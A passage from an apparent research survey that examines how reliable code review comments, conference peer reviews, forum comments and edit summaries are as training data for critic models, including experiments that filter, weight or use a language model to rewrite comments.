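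These unclear comments only partly overlap with the misaligned ones. Chen and colleagues accept a question as clear if it has a recognisable point, and give "When do we need to set 'requires_same_anchor=False?'" as an example of a relevant comment. In the 2026 audit, this comment would probably count as a question that asks only for an explanation. Conversely, Chen and colleagues criticise "please revert this change" for giving no reason, although it makes clear what to do.

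### Relevance ratings from a language model

The lowest figure, 3.3 percent, comes from a language model's ratings. In *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews*, Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2025) used Llama-3.1-70B to rate the relevance of 176,613 comments from CodeReviewer on a scale from 1 to 10. They removed the 5,895 comments that scored below 4 as irrelevant, including "This is gross" and "Same here etc :)".

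Their data may be somewhat cleaner than the pairs in the other audits. The comments probably come from the part of CodeReviewer that trains models to carry out comments, because there are more of them than in the part that trains models to write comments, and each comes with the code before and after the revision. But the judge was also answering a different question, since a comment counts as relevant if it is about the code, even if no one could have thought of it from the diff. The remark about the stackset, for example, is relevant but impossible to infer.

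The judge's average ratings show how little relevance has to do with asking for a change.

| Kind of comment | Relevance | Clarity | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribes a change | 8.52 | 7.95 | 7.19 |
| Asks for or gives clarification | 8.29 | 7.57 | 6.66 |
| Describes something | 7.14 | 6.63 | 5.61 |
| Uncivil | 5.60 | 4.34 | 4.34 |

Comments about clarification scored almost as high on relevance as those that prescribed a change. The later version of the procedure, in *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness*, even keeps "Why was this change made?" unaltered as a high-quality comment. A stricter cutoff that removed every comment scoring below 6 would still have discarded only 4 percent of the comments as irrelevant. Yet the same judge labelled only 62.6 percent of the comments as prescribing a change, and the remaining 37 percent is close to the share that Liu and colleagues called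 noisy.

The results for clarity and conciseness depend much more on the cutoff. After removing the irrelevant comments, the researchers classed a comment as low-quality if it was uncivil or if the judge scored it 6 or less for clarity or conciseness. This applied to 45.6 percent. The share would have been 5.5 percent with a cutoff of 5 and 72.3 percent with a cutoff of 7.

The same model also rewrote the comments and then graded its rewrites. Ben Sghaier and colleagues report that average clarity rose from 6.89 to 8.96 and conciseness from 7.71 to 8.05, but they appear to have switched the two original averages. Almost 99 percent of the original comments were civil, and these averaged 7.75 for clarity and 6.93 for conciseness, so the overall averages must be close to those values. With the two figures swapped back, clarity improved by about 1.3 points and conciseness by about 1.2.

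Higher ratings don't guarantee that a rewritten comment keeps the reviewer's meaning. Rewriting raised the share of comments that prescribe a change from 62.6 to 90.2 percent, although the model had instructions to keep each comment's core message. One reviewer had asked, with some swearing, whether the code should use −1 or 0 for an invalid ID. The rewritten version recommends 0 and adds a reason the reviewer never gave.

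The published estimates are easier to compare when they stand next to the question behind each of them.

| Source | Comments judged | What the judges asked | Unfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Sghaier and colleagues | 176,613, by a language model | Is the comment about this code? | 3.3% |
| Tufano and colleagues | 2,291 test examples from three tools | Does the example make sense as a test? | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | 2,438 from the validation set | Is the comment clear to a developer? | 28.8% |
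| Liu and colleagues | 270 from the training set | Does it clearly request a change? | 36% |
| Centellas-Claros and colleagues | 383 from the training set | Could a model write this actionable comment from the diff? | 48% |

These percentages don't measure how the comments affect a model. A model trained on thousands of questions like "Why do we have this flag?" may learn to produce them constantly, or it may pick up useful vocabulary with little harm. Removing such questions also leaves less training data. Measuring the effect requires training the same model on different versions of the data and comparing the results, as several teams have done.

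The audits don't establish whether the comments are correct, either. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a comment they call valid may be technically wrong, and that checking would require people who know the project. A clear request for a change that introduces a bug would be counted as good training data.

### Finding the bad pairs automatically

Liu and colleagues estimate that people would need about 2,000 hours to read the whole dataset at a minute per comment, whereas GPT-3.5 sorted the training and validation sets in 39 hours for $50. They tested GPT-3.5 on their 270 labelled comments by giving it definitions of valid and noisy comments and then each comment alone. It caught 87 of the 98 noisy comments but also rejected 109 of the 172 valid ones. The smaller Llama 3 8B caught only 50 noisy comments but rejected only 26 valid ones. On the full training set, GPT-3.5 kept 34 percent of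 the pairs and Llama 3 kept 75 percent.

Showing the models the diff as well made them worse at finding noisy comments. GPT-3.5's recall, the share of noisy comments it caught, fell from 89 to 67 percent, and Llama 3's from 51 to 20 percent. The researchers suspect that the longer input distracted the models. They also noticed that models tended to accept a comment because it contained technical terms, even if it suggested no improvement.

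Centellas-Claros and colleagues repeated the test on their own 383 pairs with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. They tried Liu's definitions, then added Liu's detailed criteria, and finally added their own groups of misaligned pairs. The results below are F1 scores for finding the misaligned pairs. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged pairs that really are misaligned:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

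| Instructions | GPT-3.5-turbo, comment only | GPT-3.5-turbo, with diff | GPT-4o-mini, comment only | GPT-4o-mini, with diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| With criteria | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| With criteria and groups | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Comparing these results with random labels, which scored 0.51, makes them look better than they are, because a filter that flagged every pair would have an F1 of 0.65, with a precision of 0.48 and a recall of 1. GPT-4o-mini came close to that when given the diff, flagging about 350 of the 383 pairs. Explaining the groups helped it slightly when it was given only the comment, but made GPT-3.5-turbo worse.

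The best score, 0.71, came from a filter that flagged about 165 of the 184 misaligned pairs and 117 of the 199 good ones. Removing the flagged pairs would raise the share of good pairs from 52 to 81 percent but discard more than half of the good data. A developer with plenty of comments might accept that loss. But a filter that reads only the comment cannot check whether the diff supports it, which is what distinguishes the context-dependent pairs from the good ones.

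A small model trained for the task can do better than a large one that is only given instructions. Chen and colleagues trained CodeBERT, which has 125 million parameters, on their labelled comments. Across the three qualities, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on clear and unclear comments) was 73 percent, compared with 64 percent for Llama 3 70B, which was given written instructions. Guessing would give 50 percent. Llama did slightly better on informativeness, the quality that comments most often lacked.

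GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini were already old when the 2026 audit appeared, and current models are far more capable, so these scores are little evidence of how well a filter could work now. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* compares Llama-3.1-70B's ratings of 1,668 comments with those of two newer models, GPT-5-nano and MiniMax-M2.5. On a scale where 1 means that two models rank the comments identically and 0 means no relation, GPT-5-nano's agreement with Llama was 0.60 for relevance, 0.50 for clarity and 0.34 for conciseness. MiniMax-M2.5's figures were almost the same. This agreement is only moderate, and it doesn't show which model was right. The 383 labelled pairs from the 2026 audit are public, so anyone can test a current model on them.

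## Audits of peer reviews, forum replies and editors' notes

Peer reviews, forum replies and editors' notes leave less of a record of what happened afterward than code review comments do. To check them, researchers have sent the same paper to two sets of reviewers, compared reviewers' claims with authors' replies, and followed forum answers for years. These studies describe what a critic model would learn from the texts, but none tests whether training on the texts improves a model's own work.

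### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice measured how often its reviewers agree. In 2014 the organisers gave a random tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyses the results, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version of the experiment from 2021.

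| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580, including 118 that the authors withdrew |

The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers in both 2014 and 2021. Committees that reject most papers would often agree by chance. Kappa, which corrects for this, was only about 0.33 in 2014 and 0.34 in 2021, less than half the kappa in the 2026 audit of code review comments.

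In 2021, the second committee rejected 50.6 percent of the papers that the first had accepted. So a developer who treats acceptance as proof of good work is using a label that another committee would reverse about half the time. The committees agreed more often on rejections, but mainly because rejections are so common.

Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the disagreement to individual opinion. They modelled each reviewer's score for a paper as

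score = f + b + e,

where f is the part that all reviewers of the paper share, b is how generous the reviewer is in general, and e is the reviewer's own opinion of this paper. The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After a correction for generosity, the shared part makes up 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or about half, of the variation in a single reviewer's scores.

Averaging several reviews reduces noise in the label less than the model predicts. With three independent reviewers, the shared part of the variance in the average score should rise to 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75, and the average scores of two committees should correlate at about that level. The actual correlation was 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021.

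Two committees can reach different decisions on a paper without either committee's reviews being wrong. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, about the split decisions. In 48 percent of the responses, the area chairs said that the paper was borderline and that there was no real disagreement. Two reviews of such a paper can list the same strengths and weaknesses but weigh them differently. In other cases, one committee found a faulty proof or closely related earlier work that the other missed. Training on reviews that missed the problem would teach a critic to miss it too.

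Agreement between reviewers doesn't make their judgement correct. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both chose papers by the number of references. They also compared the 2014 scores with citations seven years later. They found no significant correlation among accepted papers, but among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. Citations are a rough measure of quality, and the narrow range of scores among accepted papers makes a correlation harder to find. Still, a small difference in score between two accepted papers seems a poor basis for a training pair.

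### Reviewers' claims and authors' responses

The NeurIPS experiments compare decisions and scores, whereas a critic model mostly learns from the text of the reviews. In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) split reviews from two 2024 conferences into single claims and labelled 800 of the claims twice, once using only the discussion between authors and reviewers and once using only the paper. Each time, two language models did the labelling and a person settled their disagreements.

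| Reviewer's claim | Judged from the discussion | Judged from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 217 | 207 |
| Partly supported | 310 | 93 |
| Not supported | 189 | 141 |
| Impossible to tell | 84 | 359 |

The two sets of labels matched on only 175 claims. Random labels in the same proportions would match on about 163, so knowing what the discussion implied about a claim barely helps predict the verdict from the paper. Careless labelling of the discussions probably doesn't explain the low agreement, because people who checked 300 of those labels found 90 percent of them correct. The labels may differ because authors know things that aren't in the paper and have an interest in disputing criticism.

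Neither column is a reliable answer key, but the second shows that 45 percent of the claims could not be settled from the paper alone. This is a problem for any critic that reads nothing else. Some of these claims are judgements of taste or importance that no text could settle. Others may depend on other work the reviewer knew.

Reviewers can raise some objections with hardly any knowledge of the paper. Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, studied objections based on a quick rule of thumb, such as calling a result unsurprising, or calling an idea not novel without citing earlier work. GPT-4 picked out 1,776 suspicious passages from the weaknesses sections of 684 reviews of natural language processing (NLP) papers. Annotators checked 100 of these passages and judged 74 percent to be careless. That suggests about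 1,300 careless passages in total, or nearly two per review, though they may be unevenly spread.

Two PhD students sorted 500 of the passages by type. The most common type was a request for more experiments without a good reason, followed by complaints about novelty and the paper's English. The students' agreement (kappa) was only 0.31 at first and rose to 0.52 with better definitions and examples. They found it easy to recognise unproblematic passages but hard to agree on what was wrong with the others.

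A careless objection can still be true. One reviewer correctly noted that the authors had tested their method only on German, and doubted the method for that reason. "More experiments would help" fits almost any paper, so a model trained on such reviews can learn to write it without learning to read the work. People can partly repair such reviews. When Purkayastha and colleagues had PhD students rewrite 50 reviews with the careless passages labelled, judges found the new version more constructive than the original in 85 percent of comparisons. They preferred it to rewrites that followed only the conference's guidelines in 70 percent.

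Another way to judge a comment is to see what the author did about it. In *ARIES*, D'Arcy, Ross and colleagues (2023) extracted 196 requests for changes from 42 reviews of computer science papers. An expert then compared each paper before and after review and read the authors' replies.

| Authors' response | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Changed the text in a way the software could detect | 43% |
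| Made another change, such as a new figure, or one the software missed | 7% |
| Answered only in the reply to reviewers | 28% |
| Did not address the comment | 22% |

An author may change the text without agreeing with the reviewer. The authors did exactly what the reviewer asked in 68 percent of their edits. If that rate holds for the 85 comments in the first row, about 58 comments, or 30 percent of all 196, led to the change the reviewer wanted. In one of the other cases, a reviewer thought the authors were using too much of their data for training, and the authors responded by adding a sentence saying that the split was standard. A dataset that counts every later edit as a success for the reviewer would count that one too. Given the same comments, GPT-4 complied fully in 94 percent of its edits, so it deferred to reviewers more than the authors did.

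The replies also help to show which edit belongs to which comment. A second expert, who saw only the comments and the changes, matched them with an F1 score of 0.71. Among comments that had led to edits, the score was 0.79 for direct requests and 0.61 for indirect ones such as "Only one dataset was used". Experiments that train on reviews have to match the reviews to versions of the paper automatically, usually with less information.

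### Comments on answers that keep changing

On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, users can comment on an answer and anyone can suggest an edit to it. Tang and Nadi (2020), in *On Using Stack Overflow Comment-Edit Pairs to Recommend Code Maintenance Changes*, read 799 comments on 100 answers and concluded that 194 (24 percent) had led to an edit. They chose the answers for variety, with extra weight on very high and very low scores, so the rate for the whole site may differ.

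Many comments don't ask for an edit, and requests for edits often go unanswered. Sheikhaei, Tian and Wang (2023), in *A Study of Update Request Comments in Stack Overflow Answer Posts*, classed about half of 1,221 comments as requests to fix or expand an answer. Users addressed 55 percent of these requests within a day, but 36.5 percent had not been addressed after a year. So the lack of an edit is weak evidence that a comment was bad.

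To collect many pairs of comments and edits, Tang and Nadi wrote a program that links a comment to a later edit if the edit adds or removes code that the comment mentions. They checked 1,910 of its pairs and confirmed 1,482. Only 396 of the confirmed pairs, or 27 percent, were useful outside their original thread, meaning the edit changed existing code and the comment made sense on its own.

Two-thirds of comments that supplied corrected code were useful, compared with 27 percent of error reports and 11 percent of questions. People who report an error often describe a problem in their own code that a stranger's code may not have. The program also misses comments that name no code, which made up 30 percent of the 194 comments that had led to edits. "It would be cleaner to pass in all three values" can be good advice, but it names no code for the program to match.

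Tang and Nadi then tested some of the advice on working software, which few audits of critiques do. They proposed 15 of the changes to open-source projects, usually with the original comment as the explanation. Maintainers accepted ten, rejected three and had not answered the other two by publication. The researchers chose simple changes, so the results may not apply to harder ones, but forum comments can clearly contain advice that works elsewhere.

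Advice about software also goes out of date. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, searched for comments containing words like "deprecated" or "outdated" and found them in 52,177 threads. Of 669 sampled answers that they confirmed to be obsolete, users updated 20.5 percent and posted a new answer in response to 6.3 percent. These responses took 118 days on average.

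More than half of the 52,177 threads got the warning within a day of the answer being posted, which suggests that the advice was already out of date at that point. This probably exaggerates how often answers are out of date from the start, because people read and comment on new answers the most, and an answer that goes out of date five years later may never get a warning. Zhang and colleagues also searched for references to internet standards, which didn't depend on warnings. They found 10,793 answers that cited a standard since replaced by a newer one, and only 611 of them had been updated.

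However, 64 percent of the obsolete answers in the sample still worked for people with older software. Advice such as "Use the new function instead" is correct only for some versions, but just 27 percent of the warnings mentioned a version number. A model trained on the rest gets corrections without the versions they apply to.

Even a careful label can go out of date. In *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, Jallow and Bugiel (2025) repeated six security studies of the site on newer data, and four gave significantly different results. One original study had labelled a 2013 C++ snippet as insecure and never repaired. That was true in December 2018, but by July 2020 someone had fixed two of its three weaknesses. The two studies whose results held up both examined misuse of Java encryption tools, which Jallow and Bugiel think few users know enough to correct.

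Researchers often use a dataset that preserves every version of an answer, which helps them match a comment to the text it was about. But *An Empirical Study of Java Code Improvements* (2025) notes that the dataset ends in December 2020, before AI coding assistants became common.

### Votes and the order in which people see them

Early votes on a comment can influence later ones, so vote totals are an imperfect guide to which comments are good. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested this in *Social Influence Bias* by randomly manipulating ratings on a social news site. An artificial positive rating made further positive ratings 32 percent more likely and raised final ratings by 25 percent on average. Users tended to correct artificial negative ratings.

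Herding therefore inflates scores more than it lowers them. If two replies are equally good and one gets a lucky early upvote, a preference pair built from the final scores is more likely to mark that one as better. More votes don't remove this error, because later voters have seen the earlier votes. The effect might be smaller on a programming site, since readers can run the code, but the experiment didn't test that.

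By contrast, hardly anyone votes on Stack Overflow comments. According to *Are Comments on Stack Overflow Well Organized for Easy Retrieval by Developers* (2021), 87 percent have a score of zero, and the site hides 4.4 million comments by default. Sheikhaei and colleagues found that votes did not separate requests for an update from other comments. Never Work in Theory's *Reading Answers on Stack Overflow Not Enough* (2021) summarises a study in which later comments, which have had less time to collect votes, tended to be more informative. A filter that keeps only comments with several votes would discard most of the advice, including much of the best.

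### Notes that describe a change without giving a reason

Wikipedia editors can attach a short summary to each edit, and these summaries are among the few kinds of editors' notes that are public in large numbers. In *Edisum*, Šakota, Johnson and colleagues (2024) took 100 random edits to English Wikipedia from August 2023, with equal numbers from editors at four levels of experience. Two of the researchers judged each summary and also judged what a language model could work out from the diff alone. In the table, the lower figure is the number of edits for which both said yes, and the higher figure is the number for which at least one did.

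| Judgement | Edits out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The summary says what changed | 75 to 86 |
| The summary says why | 26 to 46 |
| The summary is too vague or misleading | 23 to 46 |
| A model could tell what changed | 96 to 99 |
| A model could tell why | 8 to 28 |

For at least 72 of the edits, neither researcher thought a model could work out the reason. They agreed less about reasons than about most other questions, with a kappa of 0.32 on whether a model could work them out. Experienced editors wrote fewer misleading summaries than unregistered ones, but they gave reasons no more often than newcomers did. That comparison is weak because each group had only 25 edits.

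An edit summary such as "Added links" hardly counts as a critique under the definition used here, because it doesn't say what was wrong before. Summaries of reverts, in which an editor undoes somebody else's change, are the most likely to explain what was wrong. Šakota and colleagues excluded reverts when they trained a small model to write summaries, because the reasons for them usually lie outside the diff. They also had GPT-3.5 write extra training examples and told it to describe only what had changed. A model trained on these examples wrote summaries about as well as human editors do, but its training data deliberately left out most of the reasons for edits.

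The study doesn't count how many of the missing reasons came from house style or from a conversation on another page. It gives new sources and events in the world as typical outside reasons. It also cites earlier research in which experienced editors were more likely to refer to Wikipedia's policies, so house rules probably account for some of the other missing reasons.

There is little evidence about other editors. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) describes a dataset, arXivEdits, that labels the purpose of individual edits to scientific papers, but these labels are a later reader's interpretation, not the editor's own note. D'Arcy and colleagues mention a collection of student essays with teachers' feedback, but the collection doesn't link comments to particular edits. Stack Overflow lets editors attach a message to an edit, but few do. None of these studies covers newspapers or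 book publishers, where notes are usually private and editors may cut text for lack of space or on a lawyer's advice.

### Which failures can be repaired

How serious each failure is depends partly on whether a developer can still recover what is missing.

| Kind of evidence | Main failure | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Disagreement | Several reviews of the same paper, with the authors' replies |
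| Forum comment | Staleness | The date, the software version and the answer as it stood then |
| Forum vote | Popularity | Votes from people who can't see earlier votes |
| Editor's note | Missing reasons | The discussion or style rule behind the edit, if anyone recorded it |

Peer reviews and forum comments are the easiest to repair, because conferences and websites often keep the necessary records. These records let a developer train on the range of reviewers' opinions instead of one reviewer's verdict, though they don't resolve the disagreement. Votes are harder to repair because nobody can rerun an old thread with the scores hidden. For many editors' notes, the editors never recorded their reasons, so any reason a language model adds later is a guess.

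## Training experiments with code review comments

Unsuitable comments make up 48 percent of the sample that Centellas-Claros and colleagues audited. To find out how much harm such comments do in training, researchers have compared models trained on different versions of the data. Some removed the noisy comments, some gave experienced reviewers' comments more weight, and others had a language model reword the comments. In almost all of these experiments, researchers train critic models and judge them by the comments they produce. In the few that measure whether code works, most of the supervision comes from something other than reviewers' comments.

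### Removing noisy comments

Liu and colleagues used their GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 filters to make two smaller versions of CodeReviewer's training set. Judging by the 270 comments they had labelled, about 85 percent of the comments kept by GPT-3.5 and 75 percent of those kept by Llama 3 were valid, compared with 64 percent of the full set. They also drew a random set the same size as each filtered one, because a smaller training set could change the results on its own.

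They then fine-tuned two small models on each set. One was CodeT5, which had been trained on general code. The other was CodeT5 with extra training on reviews, which Li and colleagues called CodeReviewer, the same name as their dataset. Every model wrote comments on the same 10,169 test changes, and the team used BLEU to measure how closely the comments matched the reviewers' wording. Since the test set was noisy too, the team also reported scores for 452 test comments that people had labelled valid.

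| Training set | Pairs | CodeReviewer, all tests | CodeReviewer, valid tests | CodeT5, all tests | CodeT5, valid tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 117,739 | 5.73 | 6.17 | 5.19 | 5.34 |
| Filtered by GPT-3.5 | 39,625 | 6.04 | 6.97 | 5.67 | 6.00 |
| Random, same size | 39,625 | 5.63 | 6.20 | 5.20 | 5.34 |
| Filtered by Llama 3 | 87,872 | 5.97 | 6.63 | 5.54 | 5.74 |
| Random, same size | 87,872 | 5.63 | 6.18 | 5.21 | 5.19 |

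Discarding two-thirds of the data at random did almost no harm to the model's performance, and discarding it with a filter improved performance. The stricter filter helped more, even though GPT-3.5 had rejected most of the valid comments in the labelled sample. So a developer with plenty of comments can discard many good ones without doing much harm to a model of this kind.

The gain is small, though. While setting up the experiment, the team halved the batch size (the number of examples a model processes before each update). That alone raised CodeReviewer's score from 5.3 to 5.7, more than either filter added on the full test set.

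Two of the researchers also rated comments on 100 test changes without knowing which model had written them. Average informativeness, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.44 for the model trained on the original data, 4.27 with the GPT-3.5 filter and 4.08 with the Llama 3 filter. Relevance, on a scale from 1 to 3, rose from 2.48 to 2.77 and 2.72 respectively. The ratings improved more than the BLEU scores, but they partly measure what the filters selected for. A question like "Why do we need to change this?" counts as uninformative by definition, and the filters were meant to remove such questions from the training data. A model that stops producing them gets a higher rating even if its suggestions are wrong.

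One of the paper's examples has this problem. A programmer saves a product's reference in a variable called prev_ref, just before the code replaces that reference with a new one from an event. The human reviewer wanted the variable's name in a different style. The model trained on the original data asked what the line was for, while the GPT-3.5 version correctly proposed the name previousRef. The Llama 3 version asked why the programmer didn't take the reference from the event, and its comment scored 4 out of 5 for informativeness and 2 out of 3 for relevance. But the event holds the new reference, so following that advice would overwrite the old value that the variable was apparently there to keep. The scores don't account for this because Liu and colleagues deliberately left correctness out of their ratings.

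### Giving experienced reviewers more weight

An earlier approach kept the comments but let some count for more than others. Lin, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation*, went through the history of 826 GitHub projects. For each comment, they calculated what share of the project's earlier changes its author had written or reviewed. They then multiplied the training loss for that comment by

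ω = e^(1 + s),

where s is the share. A comment from somebody who has reviewed half of a project's pull requests gets e^0.5, or about 1.65, times the weight of a newcomer's. Nobody's comment can count for more than 2.72 times as much as anyone else's.

The team first checked whether experienced reviewers write different comments from newcomers. They compared 88 comments from people with very large shares with 88 from people with no recorded history in the project. The experienced reviewers explained their reasons more often, by 34 percentage points. They also commented more on faulty logic and missing checks, while the newcomers commented more on names and layout.

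The researchers then trained twelve models, one for each combination of four ways of calculating the share and three levels of detail (the whole project, a top-level folder, or the folder containing the file). On 100 test changes, they compared these models with one trained in the ordinary way on the same 141,259 comments.

| Generated comments, out of 100 | Ordinary training | Range of the 12 weighted models |
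|---|---|---|
| Applicable to the code change | 42 | 37 to 54 |
| Makes the same point as the human reviewer | 20 | 17 to 23 |
| Suggests a fix | 27 | 24 to 42 |
| Gives a reason | 8 | 10 to 18 |
| Raises a functional problem | 7 | 8 to 16 |
| Is a confused question | 7 | 2 to 6 |

Raters counted a comment as applicable if the programmer could use it to improve the code, and they could look things up in the project when they weren't sure. That brings the measure closer to correctness than Liu's ratings. However, 54 is the best of 12 results on a single set of 100 changes, and the only one significantly better than ordinary training at the 5 percent level. One such result among 12 could easily be luck. It is more encouraging that 11 of the 12 models beat ordinary training, but they were all compared with the same baseline result of 42. If that result was low by chance, all 12 models would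 look better than they are.

The weighted models got hardly any better at making the same point as the reviewer. They mostly learned to write like more experienced reviewers, with more suggestions and explanations and less confusion. The results are mainly of historical interest because Lin and colleagues built on the CodeReviewer model from 2022. The weighting idea still applies wherever a developer knows who wrote a comment.

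### Having a language model reword the comments

Filters and weights leave the reviewers' words alone. Ben Sghaier and colleagues changed the words, producing a dataset called CuREV, and *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* adds a second version called CuREV+. The procedure has five steps:

1. Llama-3.1-70B rates the comments, and the researchers discard those it finds irrelevant. This leaves 170,718.
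2. For CuREV, the same model rewrites all of them. It sees each comment and its diff, and has instructions to be clear, concise and polite without changing the message.
3. For CuREV+, it rewrites only the 77,824 comments that it rated as uncivil, unclear or wordy. Each time, it also sees ten randomly chosen good comments as examples of style. The other 92,894 comments stay as the reviewers wrote them.
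4. The researchers select 20,000 comments and match each original with its CuREV and CuREV+ versions. Three-quarters of each set are for training and the rest for testing.
5. They train three copies of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct, a code model with 6.7 billion parameters, with identical settings. Each copy learns to write one version of the comments from the diffs.

Llama's weights are public, which avoids some of the limits of using closed models for rewriting. The matched comments also work well for training, since all three models train on the same code and only the wording of the comments differs. The BLEU scores were 7.71 for the original comments, 11.26 for CuREV and 11.05 for CuREV+. The researchers conclude that models trained on rewritten comments generate more accurate comments.

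### Why the BLEU scores mislead

The researchers scored the first of the three models against comments that people had written, the second against CuREV's rewrites, and the third against the mixture in CuREV+. The scores therefore measure how well each model predicts its own version of the comments. If one version is more repetitive, a model can score higher on it without being any better at analyzing the code.

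CuREV is very repetitive. Of its 170,718 comments, 126,340 begin with the word "consider", or 74 percent, and 17,560 begin with "consider adding a". BLEU rewards a model for learning such habits. In its usual form, it is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4),

where p₁ is the share of the generated words that also occur in the reference text, p₂ is the same for pairs of neighbouring words, and so on up to sequences of four. BP is a penalty for texts that are too short.

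Suppose a reviewer's comment, after rewriting, is "Consider adding a null check for the user name", and the model writes "Consider adding a unit test for the empty list". The two share five of nine words, three of eight word pairs and one of seven three-word sequences, but no four-word sequence. A common variant of BLEU adds one to the counts for the longer sequences so that a single zero doesn't make the whole score zero. It gives the model's comment about 31 out of 100, nearly three times CuREV's average, although the model missed the problem. If the same two points had been worded as "What if the user name is null?" and "Nobody tested an empty list", they would have shared no words and scored zero.

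*Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* concedes that the repetition may inflate CuREV's score. Repetition can't be the only explanation, because CuREV+ scores almost as high and only 6 percent of its comments begin with "consider". But Llama also wrote nearly half of the comments in CuREV+, and the writing of one language model is probably easier to predict than that of thousands of reviewers. The rewritten comments also tend to repeat names from the diff, which a model can copy. Copying the right name is useful to a programmer, so some of the gain may well be real, but the scores don't show how much.

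The CuREV comparison would have been fairer if it had scored all three models against the same human comments, as Liu and colleagues did with their filters, or if programmers had judged the models' comments without knowing which model wrote them.

### Where rewriting helps and where it invents

The two papers show several comments before and after rewriting. The best rewrites add information that the reviewer assumed the programmer could see. Others add a justification or lose a detail.

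| Reviewer's comment | CuREV version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "why is the modifier "package", better to change to private" | Makes the same request and names the variable | Clearer |
| "Why was this change made?" | Asks why the code now calls WriteTo before closing the writer | Clearer, if the reviewer meant that change |
| "Move constants at the top of the class, where they should be" | Makes the same request, citing better organization and convention | Adds a stock reason |
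| A request to move a test port to the Listener | Makes the same request because the port "seems more relevant" there | Adds a guess about the reason |
| A warning that "site" may not exist yet, with the exact check to use | Asks for a "null check" | Loses the reviewer's code |

The last of these could cause a bug. The reviewer's check is safe in Python even when "site" doesn't exist. A programmer who took the rewrite literally and tested whether the value was null could trigger an error in the situation that worried the reviewer. CuREV+ avoids this by leaving the comment alone, because Llama had already rated it good.

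Rewriting can also change how strongly a comment expresses the reviewer's opinion. One reviewer wrote "you need to use 'list_delete' here" and said, with some swearing, that the alternative, list_free, was useless. The rewrite begins "Consider using", which turns a requirement into a suggestion. It also adds an explanation the reviewer never gave, that list_free doesn't delete the list's elements. This is plausible and probably helps a programmer. The rewrite drops the remark that list_free shouldn't exist.

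Open questions are even riskier to rewrite. In CuREV, the question about using −1 or 0 for an invalid ID became a recommendation to use 0. In CuREV+, it became a suggestion to use a more explicit value or an exception, neither of which was among the reviewer's options. Another reviewer wrote "'type ReactionData' maybe?", and the CuREV+ version suggests giving ReactionData a type called FooType, a meaningless placeholder name. A model trained on these comments learns the advice as if the reviewer had given it.

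Invented reasons are common in CuREV, where "for consistency" occurs 10,877 times and "to improve" 10,489 times. Reviewers do sometimes give such reasons, but a critic trained on this text may learn to attach them to suggestions whether or not they apply.

The researchers used BERTScore, which compares texts through numerical representations of their words in context, to check whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. Identical texts score 1. The average was 0.836 for CuREV and 0.896 for the rewritten part of CuREV+, but these figures are a weak basis for ranking the two methods because they cover different sets of comments. A rewrite could also score well if it kept the reviewer's request but added a false reason.

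The same drift appears in a comment written by a trained model. The code change imported a Java class, and the rewritten comment asked the programmer to explain why. The model trained on CuREV told the programmer to remove the import because the code didn't use it. Ben Sghaier and colleagues describe this as accurate and close to the real comment. But the diff they print contains only import lines, so it doesn't show whether the rest of the file uses the class. If it does, removing the import would break the program.

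### Rewritten comments as instructions

In a second experiment, DeepSeek-Coder had to revise the code itself. For each of the same 20,000 cases, it received the original diff, the old file and one version of the comment. The researchers compared its revisions with the programmers' own by counting exact matches and by using CodeBLEU, a variant of BLEU that also compares the structure of the code and how data moves through it.

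| Version of the comment | CodeBLEU | Exact matches | Share of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 | 408 | 2.0% |
| CuREV | 0.44 | 445 | 2.2% |
| CuREV+ | 0.49 | 463 | 2.3% |

This comparison is fairer than the first because the target is the same human revision each time. The rewritten comments brought the model's code closer to that revision. Exact matches remained rare, though, and nobody ran the code to see whether it worked.

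However, the experiment involved no training. The introduction to the 2025 paper attributes the improvement to fine-tuning, but according to its methods section, the researchers used DeepSeek-Coder without further training. The result therefore shows that rewriting a comment can make it a better instruction, but it doesn't show whether training on rewritten comments makes a model better at programming.

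It is also unclear whether better wording caused the improvement. Llama-3.1-70B is about ten times the size of the model that revised the code, and it saw the diff while rewriting each comment, so it may have worked out part of the solution and included it. The researchers could have tested this by having Llama write comments from the diffs alone. If those had helped just as much, it would suggest that the reviewers' comments contributed little to the improvement.

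### Checklists based on the merged code

In Sphinx, Zhang and colleagues have GPT-4o write an instruction about the purpose of a pull request, then attempt the change using that instruction and the old code. They use the differences between its attempt and the merged code to produce review comments and checklists.

This method has the advantage of training the critic on a model's mistakes, which human reviews rarely cover. But code that differs from the merged version isn't always wrong, since there may be several good ways to make the same change. Critics trained this way can learn to criticize acceptable code just because it differs from the project's solution.

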